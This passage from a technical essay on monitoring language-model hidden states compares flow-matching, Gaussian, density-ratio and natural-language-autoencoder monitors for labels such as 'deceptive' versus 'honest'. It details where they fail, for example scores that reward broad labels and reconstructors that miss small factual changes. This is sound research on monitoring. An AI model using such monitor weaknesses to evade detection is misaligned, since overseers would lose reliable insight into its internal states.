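| Language model | UniSteer | LoReFT | CAA | RepE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.46 / 0.50 |
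| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.52 / 0.46 |

UniSteer clearly leads on Qwen2.5 7B, but LoReFT does about as well as UniSteer on Llama. The three baselines, CAA, RepE and LoReFT, are all steering methods adapted for classification. CAA uses the difference between the average states for the two labels, RepE finds the main direction in which contrasting states differ, and LoReFT learns a small edit to the state.

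The baselines don't include an ordinary logistic-regression probe, which is what a developer would try first. CAA is the closest, but it leaves out the inverse covariance that the best linear rule needs even for Gaussian states. RepE's AUROC is 0.85 on one model but 0.46 on another, which is worse than guessing, so beating it is weak evidence for a monitor. The results show that a text-conditioned generative monitor can work on real internal states, but not that it beats a probe.

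ToxiGen tests UniSteer on new text but only on a familiar kind of question, because Shi and colleagues designed the training data to cover every family of attributes in their benchmarks, and it included labels for harmlessness. The comparison also involves only two labels, and the ToxiGen table reports neither calibration nor performance under attack.

### What the round trip measures

The score has a more basic problem. Following the velocity means solving the differential equation da/dt = v(a, t, c). If the velocity is smooth enough, exactly one path runs through each point at each time, so following the path from *a* to the noisier state and then backwards returns to *a*.

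The round trip would reconstruct the state perfectly and score 0 with any label, whether "toxic", "non-toxic" or "a recipe for soup". The same would be true of a smooth network with random weights. *SteerFlow* (Dao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies the same round trip in image editing, also states that the continuous version gives exact reconstruction.

If both directions use the same velocity, any difference between labels must come from the approximation used to solve the equation numerically. UniSteer uses Euler's method, which moves in a straight line at the current velocity for one step and then computes a new velocity. Each step uses the velocity at the cleaner end of the interval on the way out and at the noisier end on the way back, and these velocities differ wherever the path bends.

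Paths bend even though the network trained on straight lines between states and noise. As *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) explains, many of these lines cross at the same point, and the network learns their average direction. Dao and colleagues bound the resulting error, ignoring higher-order terms, by

(M · Δt / L) · (e^L − 1)

where Δ*t* is the step size, *M* limits how fast the velocity changes along a path, and *L* limits how much it differs between neighbouring points. The bound is zero for straight paths and shrinks in proportion to the step size.

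UniSteer's steps are fairly coarse. In the steering experiments, the whole path from noise to state took 10 to 50 steps. For one set of benchmarks, the move away from the state was a single step of size 0.1. Shi and colleagues do not list the settings for ToxiGen, but they describe the classification cycle as short.

We can work out the single-step case by hand for an ideal network and the earlier toy state of 0.5. At *t* = 0 the mixture contains no noise, so the network's best estimate of ε is 0 and its predicted velocity is −0.5 under either label. A step of 0.1 therefore moves the state to 0.45. On the return step, the velocity is −0.561 under "deceptive", which brings the state back to 0.506, and −0.317 under "honest", which brings it back to 0.482. The squared errors are about 0.00004 and 0.0003, so the monitor correctly picks "deceptive".

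If we replace the single step with ten steps of 0.01, both squared errors shrink about a hundredfold. The likelihood of the state does not change, so the score cannot measure it.

The score is not meaningless either. For an ideal network and one step of size *h*, the reconstruction error is

ã(c) − a = h² / (1 − h) · ∇ log pₕ((1 − h) · a | c)

where *p*ₕ is the density of mixtures at noise level *h*, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction and rate of steepest increase. The score therefore measures how steep the log-density is near the state, whereas Bayes' rule needs to know how high it is. The log-density is flat at a peak, so a low score often goes with a high density. This may be why UniSteer works as well as it does.

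Steepness is misleading when one label covers a wider range of states than another. Suppose that deceptive and honest states both have mean 0, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for deceptive states and 3 for honest ones. A state of 0.5 has a density of 0.48 under "deceptive" and 0.13 under "honest", so "deceptive" fits nearly four times better. But the steepness of the log-density is 2 under "deceptive" and only 0.06 under "honest", so the single-step round trip picks "honest". It would do the same for every state except 0, where the two labels tie. A broad label such as "non-toxic" could wrongly be chosen over a narrow one for the same reason.

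Experiments on images suggest that breadth can also have the opposite effect. In *Conditioning Matters*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to add accurate details to image captions, which reduced the squared error of an Euler round trip all the way to noise and back by about 26%. They argue that a vague caption fits many images, which makes the average velocity change more sharply from place to place. This is good evidence that the solver's error depends on the text. However, both the original and the detailed captions were accurate, so the experiment does not show whether a vague true caption would give a lower error than a detailed false one.

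A more accurate solver would make this kind of monitor worse. *EDICT* (2022) describes a way to run a diffusion model so that every step can be undone exactly. In a test on 5,000 photographs, the method recovered the compressed form of every image with or without a caption, so the two conditions would tie under UniSteer's rule.

Classifier-free guidance could produce a difference even with a perfect solver. Users of diffusion models often use this technique to exaggerate a label's effect by multiplying the difference between the predictions with and without it. UniSteer's steering experiments use multipliers from 5 to 70. If the multiplier is the same in both directions, the exact round trip still returns the original state. If it applies only on the way back, the label moves the state away from where it started. *Prompt Tuning Inversion for Text-Driven Image Editing Using Diffusion Models*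 (2023) reports that image reconstructions were best when both directions used the same guidance. Shi and colleagues do not say what guidance they used for classification. A mismatch would make the score depend on how far the label moves the state, which is not a likelihood either.

### Scores closer to the likelihood

UniSteer's trained networks could support two better-founded scores without any retraining. The simpler one is the error of the 2023 classifiers, adapted to flow matching. For each label, one mixes the state with random noise and averages

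‖v(zₜ, t, c) − (ε − a)‖²

over many noise vectors and noise levels, with the same draws for every label. For an ideal network, the single-step round trip gives *h*² times this error for one particular draw, ε = 0. Random draws also test how well the label narrows down what the clean state could have been, which a draw of zero cannot do.

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis et al., 2025) used this approach with Stable Diffusion 3-m, an image model trained by flow matching. It converted the model's predicted velocity into a noise prediction, which multiplies the squared error by (1 − t)² and so changes only the weight of each noise level. Across ten benchmarks on objects, attributes, positions and counting, the model's accuracy was 39%, compared with 43% for earlier versions of Stable Diffusion that are worse at generating such scenes. Tuning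 the weights on 5% of the target data removed much of the shortfall. So a better generator is not necessarily a better classifier, and a developer might need some labelled states to choose the weights.

The other option is to compute the likelihood itself. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) shows how to do this for diffusion models, and the same formula applies to flow matching. One follows the velocity from the state *a* all the way to its noise vector *a*₁, without coming back, and computes

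log p(a|c) = log N(a₁) + ∫₀¹ div v(aₜ, t, c) dt

Here *N* is the standard Gaussian density. The divergence, div *v*, measures how much the flow spreads out neighbouring states, and including it corrects for the difference in breadth that made the round trip misleading. In the example with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3, the flow carries the state 0.5 to 1 under "deceptive" and to 0.17 under "honest". The first term alone would favour "honest", since 0.17 is closer to the peak of the Gaussian. But the integral is +0.69 for "deceptive", because the flow spreads those states out to fill the Gaussian, and −1.10 for "honest", because it contracts them, so the sum of the two terms favours "deceptive".

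The table compares all three scores in this example, with the velocity error taken at *t* = 0.5.

| Score | Deceptive | Honest | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −0.73 | −2.03 | Deceptive |
| Average velocity error (lower is better) | 0.80 | 3.25 | Deceptive |
| Single-step round trip (lower is better) | 0.00055 | 0.0000005 | Honest |

The likelihood takes a lot of computation for large states, because computing the divergence exactly for a state of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 derivatives at each step. Researchers usually estimate the divergence with random vectors instead. Solver errors also affect the likelihood estimate, but smaller steps make it more accurate, whereas smaller steps in the round trip remove the signal. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) used this type of likelihood to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues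 did not compare either alternative with the round trip, so it is unknown how much accuracy UniSteer gains or loses from its choice of score.

### States that no label fits

A monitor that picks the label with the lowest error always gives an answer, even if every label is wrong. To detect when no label fits well, it also needs an error cut-off, which a developer could set using ordinary states.

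Scoring how well a label explains the state is harder than ranking labels. When a monitor compares two labels, everything in the state that is unrelated to them tends to cancel out, as the 1,000 extra numbers did in the toy example, but it still counts toward the total error or the likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites several image studies in which the likelihood from a deep generative model did not reliably indicate unfamiliar input. One explanation is that low-level features, which are similar across datasets, affect the likelihood much more than the content does.

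In high dimensions, a monitor that flags only low densities can also miss unusual states. Suppose that states of 4,096 numbers follow a standard Gaussian. The density is highest where every number is 0, but almost every state lies at a distance of about 64 from that point. A state of all zeros would therefore be extremely unusual, but the monitor would never flag it. Typicality tests address this by also flagging unusually high densities. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes a typicality test that compares a brain recording's log-likelihood with the average on familiar data. It also describes a method that combines several statistics, including the likelihood of the noise vector and the integral of the divergence.

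Luo and colleagues suggest that a high error from their unlabelled network could flag unusual states, but leave this for future work. Such a flag would distinguish a state unlike anything in the monitor's training data from an ordinary state whose subject is not on the list of labels, which label scores alone do not do. UniSteer offers a possible test for a subject missing from the list, because its networks also learned to predict without a description. If no candidate label predicts the state better than an empty description, none of the labels helps to explain it.

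## Gaussian models of hidden states, the simplest generative monitors

A generative monitor can be as simple as the toy monitor scaled up to real states, with one Gaussian for each label and no neural network. Fitting it takes a single pass through the training states, and scoring a new state takes little more compute than running a probe. The monitor calculates the density directly from a formula, so it needs no noise levels or reconstruction score. The drawback is that it assumes the states under each label form one bell-shaped cloud.

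### From two Gaussians to one direction

In many dimensions, the log-density of a state *a* under a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ is

log p(a|c) = constant − ½ (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

The expression after the ½ is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far the state lies from the mean, relative to how much the states vary in each direction. If all labels share one covariance, the constant is the same for all of them.

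Multiplying out the squared distance gives a term aᵀΣ⁻¹a that does not depend on the label, so it cancels when we subtract one log-density from the other. For labels 1 and 0, this leaves

log-odds = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ a − ½ (μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀) + log [p(1) / p(0)]

This classifier is called linear discriminant analysis, and its weights are the ones given earlier for Gaussians with a shared covariance.

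When Σ is the identity matrix, every number in the state has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The weight vector is then μ₁ − μ₀, the average state under one label minus the average under the other. This is the difference-in-means probe, which uses the same vector as the CAA baseline. Researchers usually call it a probe, but averaging the states under each label is the generative fit for Gaussians with identity covariance, and no step minimises a classification loss. *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (2020) similarly concludes that some models satisfy the usual definitions of both "generative" and "discriminative".

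Leaving out the covariance can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose the first number in a state has mean +1 under "deceptive" and −1 under "honest", and the second has mean 0 under both. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 under either label. The difference in means is (2, 0), so the difference-in-means probe ignores the second number and classifies 84% of states correctly. Linear discriminant analysis has weights of about (10.5, −9.5) and classifies 98.9% correctly. The second number carries no information about the label by itself, but it is correlated with the random variation in the first, so the classifier can use it to subtract most of that variation.

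With two labels and a shared covariance, the classifier still chooses between the labels using one weighted sum of the state, just as a linear probe does. It models every number in the state, but its choice ignores as many directions as the probe's. Those directions affect only the state's distance from each mean, which can show that the state is far from both. If each label has its own covariance, more of the state affects the choice.

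### How many examples each fit needs

Ng and Jordan compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, which for continuous data is the Gaussian classifier with a diagonal covariance. This classifier gives each number its own variance but ignores all correlations. Both classifiers draw a linear boundary. If logistic regression directly minimises the number of errors, then with unlimited data it finds the best linear boundary, so it cannot do worse than naive Bayes.

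Naive Bayes may be more accurate than logistic regression when data is limited. For states of *n* numbers, logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to *n* to get close to its final error, but naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log *n*, because it estimates each average separately. Suppose every number lies between 0 and 1. By a standard bound, the chance that an average over *m* examples is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2e^(−0.02m). A state of 4,096 numbers has 8,192 averages across the two labels, and 635 examples per label are enough to get all of them within 0.1 with 95% probability. Doubling the size of the state raises this only to 670.

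Accurate averages do not guarantee accurate predictions, since the classifier adds up *n* terms and their errors can add up too. The argument therefore also assumes that neither label is too rare and that no variance is close to zero. A fixed share of the numbers must differ between the labels, so that the evidence grows as fast as the accumulated error. The total must also not vary too much from state to state. This last condition holds if the numbers are independent given the label, but it can fail if they are strongly correlated, as the numbers in a neural network's state often are.

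Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 small datasets. Naive Bayes generally did better with few training examples, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the number grew. In a few cases it didn't catch up, mostly on datasets too small to show whether it would have with more examples.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test on neural-network features in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. They extended the theory to more than two labels and to the logistic loss, which people minimise in practice. The two rates did not change for a fixed number of labels. For logistic regression, they had to assume that a linear classifier comes close to the best possible classifier on the features.

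They then trained both classifiers on features from seven frozen vision networks, using the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster in all 14 settings, but fast convergence does not help much if the final error is high. It had the lower error on small training sets and the higher error on larger ones in only about half of the settings, mostly those with networks pretrained on labelled or captioned images.

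The theorem gives little assurance here. It relies on an upper bound on the probability that the naive Bayes score falls near zero, where small errors change the prediction. With the values that Zheng and colleagues estimated on CIFAR-10, this bound is above 1 for all seven networks. The case for naive Bayes on deep features therefore rests on the experiments.

Regularisation also complicates the comparison. Developers normally regularise probes, but Ng and Jordan left regularisation out of their theory because it changes the family of models.

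The fast rate also does not extend to linear discriminant analysis with a full covariance. Ng and Jordan point out that the estimated covariance has no inverse when there are fewer examples than a number proportional to *n*. A classifier that exploits correlations therefore needs far more data than one that ignores them.

### Estimating a covariance with thousands of dimensions

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 examples. With that many examples, the estimated variance of a state of 4,096 numbers would be exactly zero in at least 923 directions. The formula divides by these variances, so it would be undefined.

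The estimated covariance matrix can be inverted once there are more examples than dimensions, but the inverse may still be inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions. The estimated variances then range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The inverse gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest estimates, many of which are small only by chance.

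We can calculate what this costs in the earlier example by adding 4,094 numbers of pure noise to the state. If the means are known exactly and only the covariance has to be estimated from *N* examples, a standard approximation for large *d* and *N* gives

accuracy ≈ Φ( ½ Δ · √(1 − d/N) )

Here Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the means, *d* is the number of dimensions, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With 4,500 examples, linear discriminant analysis gets 75% right, compared with 84% for difference in means. It matches difference in means at about 5,060 examples and reaches 95% at 8,192. Without the correlation, it could not beat difference in means, and would get only 76% right at 8,192 examples.

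Shrinkage is a compromise between the two. It replaces the estimated covariance *S* with

(1 − λ) · S + λ · T

where *T* is a simple matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. If *T* is a multiple of the identity, λ = 0 gives linear discriminant analysis and λ = 1 gives the difference-in-means direction. If *T* keeps only the diagonal of *S*, λ = 1 gives naive Bayes. A developer can choose λ on held-out data, much like the penalty on a probe's weights.

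Even a tiny correction to the estimated variances can be enough for good accuracy. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an image classifier from class names alone in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification*. For each class, an image generator produced 240 pictures, and DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, turned each picture into 1,536 numbers. They fitted a separate Gaussian to each class and added 0.00000001 to every variance. In at least 1,297 directions per class, this constant is the only variance, so a deviation of 0.01 in one of them lowers the log-density by 5,000. In effect, the classifier picks the class whose examples span the flat surface nearest to the image.

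This crude model scored 71.4% on ImageNet, compared with 61.4% for Li and colleagues' diffusion classifier, and took 0.03 seconds per image instead of about 1,000. Some of the gain may come from DINOv2, which the diffusion classifier did not use. A developer could do the equivalent for language models by having a model write conversations that fit a new label, running the monitored model on them, and fitting a Gaussian to its hidden states. This would let the developer specify labels in words without training a network like UniSteer's.

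Qi and colleagues also checked whether the features look Gaussian. For each ImageNet class, they found the features' principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the features vary along them. More than 60% of the components passed a normality test at the 5% level, which they took as support for the Gaussian model. But about 95% would pass if all were Gaussian, so this suggests that many are not.

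The alternative to shrinkage is projection, which reduces the state to a few directions before fitting the Gaussians. With 16 directions, the covariance has only 136 distinct entries instead of millions. But keeping the directions with the most variation can discard the ones that separate the labels. In the two-number example, keeping only the direction with the most variation reduces accuracy from 98.9% to 74%, because the useful signal is in the difference between two numbers that usually move together.

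### Earlier uses on internal features

Researchers fitted Gaussians to the internal features of image classifiers well before the recent work on language models. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) computed the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance shared by all classes. Assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as using the network's output layer, even though the features had been trained for that layer.

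They were mainly interested in unfamiliar images. An output layer can be very confident about such an image, as the toy monitor was about a state of 10, but the distance to the nearest class mean can still show that the image is unfamiliar. The table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The cut-off accepts 95% of familiar images.

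| Score | Unfamiliar images caught | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis distance, adjusted images | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis distance, adjusted images, several layers | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The plain distance detected unfamiliar images better than the highest class probability did, but not better than ODIN, an earlier method that adjusts both the image and the class probabilities. Most of the gain came from nudging each image slightly towards its nearest class before measuring the distance, which widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

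These figures also depend on having examples of the unfamiliar images in advance, since the researchers used 1,000 of them for tuning. When they tuned on artificially perturbed images instead, the detection rate for house numbers fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. A developer who wants to detect unforeseen kinds of states has no examples of them to tune on, so the lower rates are more relevant.

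The same paper added new classes without retraining, by computing each new class's mean and updating the shared covariance. The researchers started with half of the CIFAR-100 classes and added the rest one by one. They plotted accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones and measured the area under the curve. The Gaussian classifier scored 40.0%, compared with 32.9% for a classifier that picks the nearest mean by Euclidean distance and 32.7% for an output layer retrained with a limited store of old examples.

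In *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on images with many wrong labels, then replaced the output layer with Gaussians fitted to the same features and the same faulty labels. For a more robust fit, they searched each class for the most tightly clustered subset containing slightly more than half of its examples, and estimated the mean and covariance from those subsets. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were random errors, a ResNet's own output layer was 62.0% accurate, the ordinary Gaussian fit 65.9% and the robust fit 68.0%. With clean labels, all three scored about 94.8%. With the faulty labels, Gaussians with identity covariance, the counterpart of difference in means, did worse than those with a shared covariance.

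Labels such as "deceptive" may also be wrong, but the errors are probably not random. The closest experiment used labels from a weaker image classifier, which made plausible mistakes such as confusing cats with dogs. With those labels, the robust method, now combining several layers, gained only one to two points on CIFAR-10. The method would also be hard to apply to large hidden states, because the robust estimate needs more examples per class than the state has dimensions.

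*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) was the first of these studies to use a language model. To find which numbers in a word's representation carry a grammatical property such as tense, the study fitted a Gaussian with its own covariance to the representations for each value of the property, such as past and present. A Gaussian suits this because the model for any subset of the numbers is the matching part of the mean and covariance, whereas a discriminative probe needs retraining for every subset. A prior that pulls the covariance towards a diagonal matrix keeps it usable with few examples. Across 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 numbers in BERT, an early language model, were enough to capture most properties reasonably well.

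They did not compare their classifier with a discriminative probe, but Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) did so in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, for 29 combinations of language and property. The Gaussian classifier tended to be more accurate than a linear probe on random subsets of the 768 numbers in each hidden state. This comparison favored the Gaussian, because the linear probe had been trained on all 768 numbers and was given zeros for the missing ones. The Gaussian's probabilities also became extremely overconfident as it used more of the numbers, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable those probabilities are.

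### Density ratios on language-model states

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) applied the idea to modern language models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and the monitor predicted whether each answer was correct.

The researchers modeled how each number in the state changes from one layer to the next. They projected the previous layer's state onto 16 directions and used linear regression to predict the change, with Gaussian noise around the prediction. They fitted one such model to questions that the language model had answered correctly and another to those it had got wrong. For a new answer, each number in each layer then gives a log density ratio:

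log [ p(change | previous layer, correct) / p(change | previous layer, incorrect) ]

The researchers kept the 100 most informative of these ratios and gave them to a logistic regression, which learned how much weight each should have. A purely generative monitor would add the ratios up, so this method is a hybrid, with generative features and a discriminative last step. The researchers also tested a simpler version that ignores the previous layer and fits one Gaussian to each change under each label.

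The two baselines were the probability that the language model gave to its chosen answer and an ordinary sparse probe, which applied the same logistic regression to the raw states. The table gives the AUROC of each method by itself, using states from the answer token.

| Language model | Answer probability | Probe on raw states | Simple Gaussian ratios | Regression ratios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
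| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.765 |

The density ratios and the ordinary probe are both clearly better than the answer probability on Qwen and somewhat better on SmolLM. The simple Gaussian ratios beat the probe by at most 0.004, which is less than the variation between test folds on that model. Their expected calibration error was also slightly lower, at 0.025 to 0.030, compared with 0.029 to 0.038 for the probe.

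This near-tie may overstate how well the density ratios perform against the probe on raw states, which learned from much less data. The researchers fitted the Gaussians on 99,842 training questions, but trained the final logistic regressions on about 11,000 questions at a time from the test set. The probe on raw states learned only from the smaller set.

The near-tie is unsurprising for the simple version. As in the toy example, equal variances make the log density ratio a rescaled copy of the number plus a constant, and logistic regression can learn the scale without it. The ratio adds something new only when the variances differ. On Llama, the scores from the simple version and the raw-state probe correlated at 0.97.

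*Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) tested much the same design on simulated and ordinary datasets. Logistic regression on log density ratios could outperform both naive Bayes and logistic regression on the original features. Dakhmouche and colleagues found no such clear gain on language-model states. For open-ended questions, they dropped the density models to save computation and memory and used a sparse probe on the activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers.

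## Whether the score tracks the question asked

A developer who asks whether a model is being deceptive is asking about one property of its internal state. A generative score measures how well a label predicts every number in that state, and most of those numbers depend on other things, such as the topic or the last few words. Whether the score tracks deception depends on how the rest of the state affects the comparison when the monitor scores two labels.

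Suppose a model's internal state has 1,000 numbers, which vary independently with variance 1. The first has mean +1 under "deceptive" and −1 under "honest", and the other 999 have mean 0 under both. A monitor predicts the mean state for each label and picks the label with the smaller squared error. If the first number is 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the error under "deceptive" and 2.25 to the error under "honest". The other numbers add the same amount to both errors, about 1,000 give or take 45, so the choice of label changes the total by about 0.2%.

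If the monitor predicts the same values for the other 999 numbers under both labels, their error cancels out, like that of the 1,000 extra numbers in the diffusion example, and leaves a gap of exactly 2. This holds even if those predictions are badly wrong.

The errors stop cancelling when the two predictions differ in directions unrelated to the label. The monitor effectively multiplies each such difference by the state's random value in that direction, which adds noise to the comparison. The table shows the results when the errors in the two predicted means are independent.

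| Typical error in each of the 999 directions | States classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None, or the same error under both labels | 84% |
| 0.1 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 56% |

An error of 0.1 is typical for a monitor that estimates each mean from 100 states per label, and a probe fitted to so few states would also be inaccurate. With 10,000 states per label, accuracy returns to within a percentage point of 84%. But a monitor that accepts any label as text, like UniSteer, may not have been trained on any states with the label it is given. Its errors then depend on how a general-purpose network responds to the wording, and collecting labelled states reduces them only if the developer retrains the network.

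### A reconstructor as a monitor

Most of the evidence on real states comes from natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder turns data into a code and rebuilds the data from that code, which here is a short English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built them at Anthropic from two modified copies of the monitored model (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The verbaliser receives a state in place of a word and writes a description of the state. The activation reconstructor, which keeps only the model's layers up to the one that produced the state, reads the description and outputs a state.

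The first stage of training uses summaries that Claude wrote of the text behind each state. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the state, and the reconstructor learns to produce the state from the summary. The two then train together. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared distance between its output and the original state, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make this distance small. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average state and 1 for perfect reconstruction. This fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

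The descriptions often get details wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often true than claims about specifics, and they advise reading the descriptions for their themes.

A developer can use the reconstructor as a generative monitor without the verbaliser. For each candidate description *c*, the reconstructor outputs a predicted state AR(c), and the monitor compares it with the actual state *h*:

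score(c) = cos(AR(c), h) = AR(c) · h / (‖AR(c)‖ ‖h‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos, so the description with the highest cosine also has the lowest reconstruction error. The predicted state does not depend on *h*, so the developer computes it only once per description. After that, scoring a state takes about as much compute as running a linear probe.

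In fact, the choice between two descriptions is a linear probe. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two predicted states, scaled to length 1, the first description wins when

(r₁ − r₂) · h > 0

This is a weighted sum with weights r₁ − r₂ and no bias. An ordinary probe gets its weights from labelled states, whereas this monitor gets them from the wording of the two descriptions. Like the difference-in-means probe, it leaves out the covariance.

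### True accounts and near-misses

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this monitor on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using 96 and 93 real chatbot conversations respectively and a publicly released autoencoder for each model. A language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of each conversation: its topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did or what the assistant did. It then changed one or two claims to produce near-misses. For example, one near-miss changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one.

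The test was designed to compare each true account with eight false ones, but quality checks left many sets with fewer. The new words in a near-miss could not appear anywhere in the conversation. Given the conversation, a language model also had to pick the true account over the false one, whichever came first.

A monitor's score is the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. Since edited accounts may look edited, a monitor could beat 0.5 without using the state at all. Denamganaï therefore reran each monitor with evidence from a different conversation. The resulting score is the floor, and the gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

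gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

An easier test used the same true accounts but replaced the near-misses with true accounts of other conversations. It measured whether a monitor can identify the right conversation.

The reconstructor monitor described above reads the state, while a second version reads only the verbaliser's explanation *z* and scores each account by cos(AR(c), AR(z)). Denamganaï also gave the explanation to a language-model judge, and gave the transcript to the same judge to show what was achievable. The table shows the gains for Qwen, and an asterisk marks gains that were not statistically significant.

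| Monitor | Reads | Right conversation | Near-misses | Near-misses, true account reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstructor | State | 60.2% | 17.7% | 2.4%* |
| Reconstructor | Explanation | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0%* |
| Language-model judge | Explanation | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | State | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9%* |
| Language-model judge | Transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |

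The first four monitors identified the right conversation fairly well, with gains of 58% to 74%, but did much worse on near-misses. The pattern was similar for Gemma. The reconstructor monitors gained at most 28% on near-misses and nothing significant after rewording, while the judge that read Gemma's explanations gained about 25% in both cases. The problem also occurs without autoencoders. The judge gained 19% when it instead read a description of Gemma's state by an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about states.

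Even the 18% gain overstates how useful Qwen's reconstructor is. With the right state, the reconstructor ranked the true account above a near-miss 53.7% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. The gain is as large as 18% only because the figure with the wrong state was 43.8%. When the true account was reworded, the figures fell to 41.4% with the right state and 40.0% with the wrong one. The reconstructor then favoured the near-misses with either state, so the wording probably affected r₁ − r₂ more than the facts did.

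The near-misses were not obscure. The checks favoured the judge that read the transcript, because a similar judge had already removed the doubtful cases. But a small model that only predicts whether one text implies another also gained 63% from the transcript. A developer who has the transcript would not need a state monitor for such questions, but the questions are useful as a test because their right answers are known.

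### Why details get lost

Denamganaï conjectures that near-misses are hard because a reconstructor gives almost the same output for almost identical texts. I doubt that this similarity is enough to make them hard. The ranking depends only on the sign of (r₁ − r₂) · h, so a tiny difference in the right direction ranks the texts as well as a large one. Denamganaï also sketches a bound, which assumes that the random variation in the score gap stays the same size as the two texts become more alike. But the score is a fixed function of text and state, so that variation has to shrink too.

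A more likely reason is that training barely penalises a reconstructor for getting a detail wrong. Each training step compares one description with one state, so the reconstructor never has to distinguish a true description from a similar false one. A single detail also accounts for little of the variance in the states. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description. It explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for a full autoencoder that read the states at those 12 positions.

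In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual details by changing one specific claim at a time in the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of 1,517 changes made the reconstruction clearly worse. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test often misses information that the state is known to contain. The test also counts only drops in reconstruction quality above a certain size, whereas a monitor that ranks two descriptions can use a drop of any size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but not reliably in any single case.

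Some details may also be missing from the state or hard to extract from it. Dingeto trained probes on the same Qwen states, and the probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist.

The linear probe in Denamganaï's study supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. It predicted a text embedding, a vector that summarises the meaning of the whole conversation, and picked the account whose embedding was most similar. When Denamganaï replaced the prediction with the true embedding, the gains on near-misses rose from 17.3% to 80.8% for the original wording, and from 4.9% to 59.7% after rewording. The embedding therefore held most of the necessary detail, and the probe failed to recover it from the state. But the probe had only 700 training conversations for states of 3,584 numbers. Like the reconstructor, it also had to capture the whole conversation, which developers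 don't normally use probes to do.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

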